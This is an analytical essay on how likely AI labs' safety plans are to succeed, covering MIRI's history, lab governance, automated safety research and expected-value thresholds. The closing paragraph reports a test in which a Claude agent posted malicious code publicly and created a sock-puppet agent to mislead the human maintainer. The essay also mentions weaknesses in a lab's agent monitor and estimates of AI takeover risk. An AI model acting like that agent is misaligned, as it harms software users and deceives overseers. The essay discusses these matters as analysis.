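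Someone should have identified the plan's distinguishing feature before the results of past efforts came in, because a feature unrelated to success can look predictive by chance. Suppose 5 of 100 past efforts succeeded, and 40% of all efforts share a feature that has no effect on success. There is about a 9% chance that at least four of the five successes have that feature, which would make it look at least twice as common among successes as among efforts overall. Anyone who checks 20 independent features like this has an 84% chance of finding at least one that looks this predictive.

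Finally, the feature has to last for as long as the plan depends on it. If the lab's careful culture has only a 50% chance of lasting, the forecast is about 14%, halfway between the 27% for efforts with such a culture and the 1.7% for those without one. The best sign that the culture will last is that it has already survived a decision in which the lab gave up money or part of its lead.

### The 2013 dispute over MIRI's chances

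People argued about most of this in 2013, when Peter Hurford, who later co-founded the research group Rethink Priorities, asked how MIRI knew that it had a "medium" probability of success. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. At the time, it aimed to build "Friendly AI," meaning advanced AI that would reliably be good for people. The word "medium" mattered because Yudkowsky rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world justifies a donation, so the case for donating to MIRI depended on its chance of success being more than tiny.

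Yudkowsky's main reason was that hardly anyone else was working on the problem, and he said it is harder to add much to work that many people are already doing. He also saw no reason to expect a mathematical problem to be harder to make progress on just because it was important. A commenter replied that he accepted MIRI could make progress but doubted it would succeed, because it had one chance to get the answer right and was racing people working on something easier, so it could be 80% finished and still lose.

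When pressed for a number, Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to estimate one, because people sometimes do things that look impossible. He had done a few himself. In a role-playing exercise, he played an imprisoned AI and talked people into letting him out. His very popular Harry Potter fan fiction also attracted medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad to MIRI's work. He objected to what he called antiheroic epistemology, the habit of considering it presumptuous to think you might do better than your reference class. He thought planners should keep working on the hardest part of the problem, since that is how people find opportunities they couldn't have foreseen.

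Shulman was then a research fellow at MIRI and thought its work was worthwhile, but he gave it less than a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. He pointed out that overconfidence is common among both successful and failed entrepreneurs, and that the successful ones often fail at their next attempt, though their odds are somewhat better. He said that most people who reason as Yudkowsky did never achieve anything heroic.

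The great successes also had ordinary reasons in their favor. According to Shulman, Google's founders committed fully only after they had an algorithm whose commercial value investors could see. Based on what an expert could have known at the time, Apple's founders had a medium chance of doing nicely and between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of doing enormously well, which was a reasonable gamble for young enthusiasts.

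Shulman accepted that evidence about a particular person can justify expecting more than the crude average. Before Facebook existed, he thought Mark Zuckerberg had more potential as an entrepreneur than anyone else he knew, because of his intelligence, ambition and record in programming and business. He wanted to know what comparable evidence there was for MIRI.

Yudkowsky offered the example of Quixey, a search startup. He had thought its idea was too weak, but Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, predicted that it would succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried. Quixey then got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, and he concluded that Vassar could spot such people in advance. Shulman answered that he had heard Vassar say similar things about a number of people and projects, most of which had not done as well. Quixey itself later shut down,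 in 2017. Praise is weak evidence when the person giving it also praises many who fail.

Yudkowsky said that when people doubted him, he usually replied that he would go ahead and do it, and they could explain afterward why it had been predictable or a fluke. Shulman objected to this reply because "you make it before failing too." He listed earlier Yudkowsky projects that had come to little, including a programming language, a design for general AI and some commercial software. He also asked when Yudkowsky had predicted the success of his fan fiction, because he remembered hearing such claims only after demand was obvious.

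Yudkowsky and Shulman tried to agree on a test in advance. Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive achievement that would make Shulman abandon his framework. Shulman said he would stop complaining if a small MIRI team made two advances in AI as big as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks. He would also concede if independent AI experts, ideally without knowing whose work they were reading, judged MIRI's workshops many times more productive than those of similarly qualified researchers. Yudkowsky replied that academics are terrible judges of anything without overwhelming evidence, and they never settled on a test.

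MIRI has not built a Friendly AI. In December 2020 it announced that the research program it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and since 2024 it has mostly campaigned for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. This failure is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky. If "medium" meant a 30% chance of success, MIRI would still fail 70% of the time, compared with 99% if its chance was 1%, so failure is only 1.4 times as likely on the pessimistic estimate. The lack of an agreed halfway point matters more, because observers could have learned much more from a partial result.

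### *Inadequate Equilibria*

Yudkowsky developed his side of the argument in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about how to tell when a person can reasonably expect to do better than established institutions. Beating the stock market is very hard because anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit by correcting it. Many other institutions have no such mechanism. Decision-makers may gain nothing from a better result, or the people who know better may be unable to convince them. A system can also get stuck because nobody can improve it by changing alone.

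One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight. Its officials weren't paid according to how the economy did, and a trader who knew they were wrong couldn't make money by fixing the policy. So a few outside economists could plausibly be right when the bank was wrong. Another example is his wife's winter depression, which a standard light box had failed to cure. He wondered whether much more light would help, and found no sign that researchers had tried it. He spent about $600 on bulbs, and the extra light seemed to work.

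This argument improves on saying that the impossible can sometimes be done, because it includes a specific reason why others failed or never tried, as the relevance test requires. But knowing why nobody has filled a gap is no reason to think that a particular person can fill it. The light bulbs were cheap and produced a result within weeks, while a safety plan for advanced AI may allow only one attempt. The argument is also much stronger for MIRI in 2013 than for a lab in 2026. Twelve companies now publish AI safety policies, so no lab can claim to be the only one working on the problem.

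The book's last chapter, "Hero Licensing," is a dialogue set in 2010. Pat Modesto tells a fictional Yudkowsky that he has no right to expect his Harry Potter story to become one of the most popular ever written, because so many people write Harry Potter stories and so few have that kind of success. The fictional Yudkowsky talks about the details of the story and his readers. He comes to think that Pat is really objecting to his status and would want him to hold some sort of license before attempting anything so ambitious.

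Some objections to ambitious plans are surely about status. But the real Yudkowsky published this dialogue years after his story had succeeded. Writers who reasoned the same way and found no readers don't publish dialogues about it, so a reader can't tell from this one how often such confidence is justified.

Gregory Lewis took the opposite view in his essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), arguing that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed. Yudkowsky's answer to such views is that a rule meant to restrain cranks also makes people with good evidence ignore that evidence. Hanson had suggested a compromise in 2009. He accepted that unusual views are wrong more often than standard ones, and said that anyone who wants outsiders to believe an unusual view should point to visible signs that correlate with such views being right.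 By Hanson's standard, even a lab that knows its likelihood ratio is high would need to show outsiders a feature they can check.

### Unusual governance

Labs often say that their legal structure protects their plan from commercial pressure. In 2023, Anthropic announced an arrangement under which a trust gains the power to choose most of the company's board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. This is directly relevant to why safety promises fail, because competition has led every leading lab to weaken its own. Anthropic also described the arrangement well before anyone could know whether it would work.

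The plan's governance structure is not rare among AI companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, and DeepMind later spent years negotiating unsuccessfully for more independence. xAI started as a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider society as well as its shareholders, and gave up that status in 2024.

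Only OpenAI's structure has gone through a severe public test. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss him but too little support to make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees might do better in a similar dispute, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Until something tests the trust, its likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1.

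### Safety-minded staff

In 2013 Yudkowsky's case for MIRI rested partly on how much its staff cared about safety. He thought mainstream researchers were capable of large projects but cared ten or a hundred times too little to avoid the many mistakes that would each be fatal. Since then, people who care a great deal about safety have helped found or run several leading labs. Rival labs recruit from the same small group, so having such people on staff is no longer rare.

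Concern among a lab's leaders doesn't seem to determine how fast the lab moves. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to *OpenAI同日发布两份文件* (吕, 2026), he wrote that no lab can align and monitor its models reliably enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the same weekend, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research.

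Careful staff may still prevent many ordinary mistakes. They can also refuse to do something they consider reckless, though such refusals are hard for outsiders to see because nothing happens. But when they leave in protest, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team did, the lab loses that protection just when its plan is under strain.

### AI that does the safety research

The most distinctive feature of current plans is that AI may do much of the safety research. During the 2013 dispute, Shulman argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not much smarter than people but ran 1,200 times as fast should be able to do it in less than a month. Dai replied that such AIs would probably be better at making AI more capable than at making it safe, because the hardest safety problems are philosophical rather than technical.

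No lab has anything close to Shulman's AIs, but the labs have moved a long way toward them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents are speeding up its research. In October the agents finished, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development," according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

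The evidence from Anthropic is about the overall pace of progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life."

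Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The 80% is also in dispute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

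Automated research is relevant to why earlier efforts failed, because many of them ran out of time. It is also new. Nobody working on an AIDS vaccine in 2000 had machines that could finish half a day's research alone, so the success rate of such projects is a less reliable guide to a lab that has them. But automated research can't make one leading lab more likely to succeed than another, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have it and any lab with similar models can get it. It also has some precedent as a safety plan, because OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team meant to build an automated alignment researcher to work on making models pursue their makers' aims.

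The larger problem is that the same agents also speed up capabilities research, which creates the danger. Suppose that without them, a lab would need ten more years to finish its safety research, and its models would become dangerous in six. If the agents double the speed of both kinds of research, the safety research takes five years and the models become dangerous in three, so the lab is still too late. Safety research would have to speed up about 1.7 times as much as capabilities research to finish in time.

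Equal acceleration can even leave the lab worse off, because some of the work can't go faster. If two of the ten years go to passing new laws and running trials with human participants, doubling the speed of the rest only cuts the total to 2 + 8/2 = 6 years. The lab then needs twice as much time as it has, up from 1.7 times.

It is unclear which kind of research AI speeds up more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Some safety tasks also have clear answers, including searching for flaws in safeguards, a task Anthropic automated ahead of schedule in October. Showing that a model has no dangerous aims is not such a task, and Dai's worry applies fully to it. A lab also has to trust the agents that do the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found weaknesses in the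 system that OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems.

Much depends on how a lab divides its resources. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If safety research follows a similar formula, a safety team that gets twice the labor from AI, but no extra computing power, will work 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast. A capabilities team that gets twice as much of both will work twice as fast. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped this check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. There may have been an innocent reason, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether its most promising feature is mainly helping its safety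 plan or mainly shortening the time the plan has.

Labs may also notice too late how far the automation has gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

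### Plans that rest on an international slowdown

Some plans depend on governments or labs agreeing to slow down. According to Kahn, Pachocki hopes labs will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, and he also wants mandatory rules. An agreement would address the reasons safety plans fail more directly than any other feature of a plan, because it would reduce competition between labs and give researchers more time.

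However, people have often supported a slowdown before, and their support has rarely held up under pressure. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful rival that came close to building advanced AI first. No lab has yet received such help. In March 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but no leading lab did. The September 2026 endorsements at least come from the people who would have to carry out the slowdown.

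A plan like this also moves from one reference class to another, international agreements to restrain a technology, whose record is mixed. Countries phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. But the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, ended a joint pause in nuclear testing in 1961, and ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

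A forecaster has to combine the two records. If the chance of an effective agreement is 20%, and a safety plan would have a 50% chance of working with one and a 5% chance without, the overall chance is

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14%.

This is nearly three times the base rate, but most of the improvement depends on governments and rivals rather than on the lab. There may also be little time to reach an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts AI that can fully take over its own improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

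A slowdown and automated research could complement each other. For the lab that needs ten years and has six, a pause in capabilities work would have to last four years for the safety research to catch up. If AI doubles the speed of both, two years would be enough, or three if some of the safety work can't go faster. The pause helps this much only if safety research continues at full speed. Tadepalli thinks his findings favor rules that restrict the computing power labs use for research, but a simple limit would slow safety research as well. Exempting safety research would require inspectors who can see how each lab divides its computing power, and METR did not get to check that at Anthropic.

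## What to do with a plan that will probably fail

A plan that will probably fail can still be worth trying. Shulman defended MIRI on these grounds in 2013, although he gave it a low chance of success. He compared it to malaria research, where most labs would never invent a vaccine, and to asteroid tracking, where astronomers were far more likely to learn that nothing large was coming than to find an asteroid in time to stop it. People had spent more than $100 million on asteroid tracking, even though Shulman put the risk from an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about 1 in 100 million a year. At the same rate of spending for the risk involved, he thought a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe for all of humanity would be worth trillions of dollars.

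In both examples, failure wastes money but does little other harm. When a low base rate reduces the chances of several such plans by the same proportion, their ranking doesn't change, so a lab should lower its expectations but still choose the same plan.

### When failure does harm

Pessimism can change the choice when a failed plan leaves things worse than if nobody had tried. Let G be the gain from success and L the loss from failure, both compared with not trying. If the chance of success is p, the plan is worth

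p × G − (1 − p) × L,

which is positive only when

p > L / (G + L).

If success gains G = 3 and failure loses L = 1, the plan is worth pursuing when its chance of success is above 25%. A lab that gives the plan a 40% chance should go ahead, because the plan is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the lab lowers its estimate to 10% after considering the base rate, the plan is worth −0.6, and the lab would do better not to pursue it.

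A little pessimism can change which plan is best. Suppose the lab could instead choose a modest plan with a 30% chance of gaining 1 and no loss if it fails. That plan is worth 0.3, half as much as the bold one. Cutting both plans' chances by a quarter reverses the order. The bold plan, at 30%, is then worth 0.2, and the modest one, at 22.5%, is worth about 0.23.

The leading labs' plans all involve building frontier AI systems, so their failures could do a great deal of harm. Say a lab thinks the world has a 30% chance of a safe outcome if it stays out of the race. If it joins and its plan goes as intended, the chance is 60%. If the plan breaks down, the chance is 20%, because the lab will have made the race faster. G is then 30 points and L is 10, so the threshold is again 25%. With a 10% chance that the plan goes as intended, joining gives the world a

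0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24%

chance of a safe outcome, which is worse than staying out.

The answer depends heavily on the 30% estimate of the world's chance without the lab. If that chance were only 15%, even a failed plan would be an improvement, and the lab should join whatever its plan's odds of success. So people who agree that a lab's plan will probably fail can still disagree about whether the lab should exist. Nobody can measure how the world would do without the lab, and its founders have a motive to guess low.

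The people who receive G are also not always the people who suffer L. A successful lab makes its shareholders rich, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never agreed to the risk. A company that counts its own profits in G but leaves strangers' losses out of L will set its threshold much too low.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that even work meant purely to make AI safer can do harm. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't keep her from falling eventually. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because she would only break a few bones if she fell now but could die if she fell from higher up.

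Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

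The argument concludes that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false. They don't object to sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

The first premise is the easiest to relax. Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of harm. Safety work has a probability s of preventing failure altogether, and otherwise it delays the failure until AI is powerful enough to do D units of harm. The work is worthwhile if (1 − s) × D is less than 1, which means

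s > (D − 1) / D.

This is the same threshold as before, with G = 1 and L = D − 1. If a delayed failure would be twice as bad, safety work has to succeed half the time; if ten times as bad, 90% of the time.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety work can be so reliable, because fallible people have to write the code and the rules. They argue that near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, while doing damage requires none. They accept that powerful AI could help with safety too, but warn that even a brief period in which it was better at causing harm than at preventing it could be disastrous.

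These are reasons to expect a failure, but they don't make one certain. A constant 10% risk each year would lead to failure sooner or later. If the risk started at 10% and halved every year, the total chance of failure would never exceed about 19%. Human error may well keep the risk from falling that far, but even at a constant 1% a year, the chance of going 69 years without a failure would be about 50%.

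The second premise matters less if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be. If an early failure would already kill everyone, D is close to 1 and almost any safety work is worth doing. The paper's reply is that an AI could do worse than kill people, by enslaving or torturing them. Without that possibility, the argument is strongest for someone who thinks today's models could cause only a limited disaster.

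The third premise looks true of some safety measures. Anthropic will presumably end its November pause on releases once its safeguards catch up, so those safeguards are a bit like chalk, which helps a climber go higher. But other labs might keep climbing without safeguards, and withholding safety measures would then only make them fall sooner and more often. Some measures, such as a tested way to shut down a misbehaving model, also give a lab little help in climbing and are closer to a net. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their argument is harder to apply to handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber up but also let her slow her fall.

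They are less convincing when they respond to the hope that a serious first failure would at least teach people how to avoid the next one. They argue that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. That would follow if the climbs had no effect on one another, but what a climber learns from one fall can affect the next climb.

### Trying against the evidence

The threshold formula treats p as something to estimate, but p depends partly on what the planner does. In *Evidence and agency*, Marušić (2015) asks what we should believe when we resolve to do something we know will be difficult. If most people who make a certain resolution break it, the evidence suggests that we will too. Believing we will keep it goes against that evidence, but if we expect to break it, we don't seem to have seriously made it.

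A researcher whose plan will probably fail could promise only to try. In 3:16 AM's *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić grants that it is hard to say what more anyone can do than try, but he thinks such a promise is somehow wrong. He thinks that if the goal is important to us, we can rationally believe, even against the evidence, that we will do what we resolved to do.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe someone thinking of running a marathon that assigns places by lottery. She can only predict whether she will get a place. If she also treats her training as something to predict, she is estimating what she will do instead of deciding whether to train.

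An AI lab's plan involves uncertainty about both what the lab will choose to do and whether its research will succeed. If a lab has a 50% chance of keeping its commitments and an independent 40% chance of finishing the research in time, it has a 20% chance of doing both. If its executives can ensure that it keeps its commitments just by deciding to, that chance rises to 40%. Deciding can't raise it further, because no decision will make the research succeed.

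However, a lab's current executives can't decide what their successors will do under pressure, and all the leading labs have already weakened earlier commitments. Regulators and the public therefore have to keep using the 50% estimate. Executives who want to resolve this uncertainty could give someone outside the company the power to enforce the lab's commitments.

Morton and Paul observe in *Grit* that people often quit because they lose confidence that more effort will pay off. Gritty people have what Morton and Paul call epistemic resilience, which means they stay confident through setbacks that would discourage others. Morton and Paul think such resilience can be rational up to a point, depending partly on whether the person faces severe scarcity or oppression.

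Marušić's reply, *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), raises the problem of how a person's reasoning before she commits to a goal fits with her reasoning afterward. Suppose a lab will pursue a plan only if it has at least a 25% chance of success, and the evidence could reasonably support any estimate from 15% to 30%. Before starting, the lab uses 15% and declines. If it had already started, grit would let it use 30% and continue. The lab could therefore make the plan acceptable just by starting it, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

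Grit is also easier to defend when failure would mostly hurt the gritty person. A struggling novelist who ignores the odds mainly risks her own time, whereas a lab that ignores them risks other people's lives. Some philosophers think people can seriously decide to do something if they only hope, and don't believe, that they will succeed. That view suits a lab better, since its staff can hope the plan works and still use the 15% estimate when they decide whether to continue.

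### How insiders act on low estimates

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He thought that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The best plan he knew of was either to get lucky or to have AI solve the problem.

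He joined because he thought the job might be where he could help most. He believed Anthropic was good for the world on balance, but said his decision didn't depend on this, because a person can do good inside a harmful organization. He accepted, as a first approximation, that an employee strengthens whatever the organization is already doing, but the details of the particular job can outweigh that.

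Carlsmith also considered whether decision theory gave him a reason to stay away. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps each lab should follow the policy it wants every lab to follow. Much like Karnofsky, he answered that some developers intend to race whatever the others do, so their choices aren't correlated enough with those of careful people. One could instead follow the policy those developers would adopt if they had wiser views, but he found this less natural.

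This is a good answer about reckless rivals, but it doesn't cover other safety researchers deciding where to work, whose choices are most likely to match Carlsmith's. If they all reason as he did, many will end up at the same company. Carlsmith acknowledged that this could lead to groupthink and make people reluctant to criticize Anthropic, and he decided to accept those risks.

Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would. A commenter objected to his taking company shares, since he would lose money if his work showed that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the shares for now and arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. His clearest condition for leaving was finding that the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted.

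Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic. In a post on April 1, 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity." The title was a joke, but most of the argument was serious. He thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero, and that people would find it easier to stay motivated if they aimed to improve the odds slightly rather than to win. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one point. Ten projects that each doubled the odds would raise a 0.1% chance to about 51%.

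The points are a poor guide to how much good a project does, though. A project earns one point for raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the same for raising it from 33% to 50%, even though the second increase is about 170 times as large.

Yudkowsky also warned against betting everything on a clever scheme because "we're all dead anyways" if it fails. The threshold formula shows how extreme pessimism can make such a scheme look reasonable. Suppose a scheme saves everyone if it works and kills everyone if it doesn't, and the chance of survival without it is b. Then G = 1 − b and L = b, so the threshold is b. Someone who puts b at 1% should, by this formula, accept a scheme with a 2% chance of working. But if b is really 50%, accepting it cuts humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 2%.

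In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the strategy behind "death with dignity" but found the slogan depressing. He preferred the card-game idea of playing to your outs, in which a player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. Commenters objected that people worried about AI can't list their outs, as card players often can. Anyone who wrongly thinks there is only one way left to win may ruin other ways that nobody has noticed. One out may be that the danger is smaller than it seems, in which case it is better to keep acting sensibly.

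In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took a less gloomy approach and roughly estimated the risk of an AI takeover under five plans with different levels of support for safety.

| Plan | Support for safety | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement buys about ten years | 7% |
| B | The US government helps buy one to three years | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of several months on safety | 20% |
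| D | A few dozen or fewer worried employees at a company that mostly isn't | 45% |
| E | Almost none | 75% |

By these figures, persuading a company to move from D to C removes 25 points of risk, while a campaign that moved the world from D to A would remove 38. If the first project had a 10% chance of success, the second would need a chance of just under 7% to remove as much risk on average. A more ambitious plan can therefore be better even if it is less likely to work, as long as its failure does no extra harm.

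### Warnings in November 2026

Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen would be to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He put the risk near 50% if labs took no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

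In an interview published a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution as they improve.

Christiano wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thinks securing them could take six to twelve months. If a lab slowed down later without that security, an adversary could steal its work and get ahead. Pausing now to build the security would make it easier to stop later, which is valuable to someone who expects the current plan to fail. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, admitted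 that few people share his view.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to use future models only inside the companies. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

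The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't report what share of the staff agreed with them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and noted that it had delayed training one recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's spokesperson also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is right about some of the dangers. Criminals would find an internal model harder to misuse, but it could still escape control, or someone could steal it. The public would also lose most of the benefits. In the threshold formula, internal use reduces G and removes only part of L, so it could be worse than either a careful release or no new model.

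### Preparing for the plan to fail

If a lab thinks its plan has a 10% chance of working, it should spend some effort planning for the other 90% of cases. One option is to switch to a different kind of plan, as MIRI did in 2024 when it turned from research toward policy. A drawback of the switch was that MIRI had spent years on mathematics and had less experience of politics.

A fallback plan can also do harm if it fails. In July 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published a plan for a slower path to superintelligence, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list rather than a prediction. One objection in *Plan A by AI 2040* is that if the plan's deal broke down, the race that followed could be faster and more dangerous than one without a deal. The reply is that speed may not be a major cause of the risk.

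This objection is weaker the more dangerous the present path is. Suppose a deal that holds would leave a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a deal that breaks down would add 10 percentage points to the present risk. If the present risk is 10%, the gain from a deal that holds (G) is 8 points and the loss from one that breaks down (L) is 10, so the deal lowers expected risk only if it has more than about a 56% chance of holding. If the present risk is 40%, G rises to 38 and the threshold falls to about 21%. A lab that has become pessimistic about its own plan should therefore be more willing to support an uncertain agreement.

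*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends planning for several scenarios at once and looking for the path to success that depends on the fewest conditions. It cites a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who compare four scenarios and favor building the ability to halt AI development. Counting conditions is a useful start, but how hard each one is to meet also matters. If the conditions are independent, a plan that needs five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, succeeds 33% of the time, while a plan that needs two, each with a 50% chance, succeeds 25% of the time.

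Several plans together have a better chance than one if they fail for different reasons. Three independent plans with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works, while three plans with the same fatal flaw still give 10%. But splitting a budget among plans weakens each one. If a three-way split cuts each plan's chance to 5%, the combined chance is 14%, still better than the 10% from fully funding one plan. If it cuts each to 3%, the combined chance is under 9%, and funding one plan is better. Running several plans is also a bad idea if they are dangerous when they fail, because each additional plan adds to the risk of harm.

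A lab also has to decide when to give up. In a 2025 proposal, Anthropic described auditing a model for signs of bad aims during training, and returning to an earlier point to try again if it finds any. If the attempts keep failing in consistent ways, the company should change plans. The proposal doesn't set a maximum number of attempts, but a limit would be useful. Suppose the audit passes every safe model and 10% of unsafe ones. A model that passes then has a 71% chance of being safe if the training method produces safe models 20% of the time, but only a 17% chance if the method works 2% of the time. Seven failed audits in a row are about four times as likely with the worse method, so a pass on the eighth attempt deserves much less trust than a pass on the first.

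Deciding in advance when to stop guards against the kind of persistence that makes a lab trust its plan more once it has begun. The drawback is that a crude rule may stop a good project. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he couldn't name a capability level at which Anthropic should halt. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve, including whether other companies would join it. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision to people who will be under great pressure to continue.

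Outside reviewers can help with that, and they are most useful when a plan is close to the threshold. Without a review, the lab should turn down the earlier plan with G = 3 and L = 1 if it has a 20% chance of working. If a reviewer approves 80% of plans that would work and 20% of those that would fail, an approved plan has a 50% chance of working and an expected value of 1. The reviewer approves 32% of such plans, so the review is worth 0.32 to the lab before costs, compared with zero for turning the plan down without one.

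If a lenient reviewer approved 60% of the plans that would fail, an approved plan would have only a 25% chance of working. That is exactly the threshold, so the review would be worthless. A lab that picks and pays its own reviewers may end up with a reviewer this lenient.

Thorough reviews take time and require access that could leak secrets, but they can reveal behavior that changes the forecast. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site, then created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to persuade the human in charge of the code that the request was reasonable.
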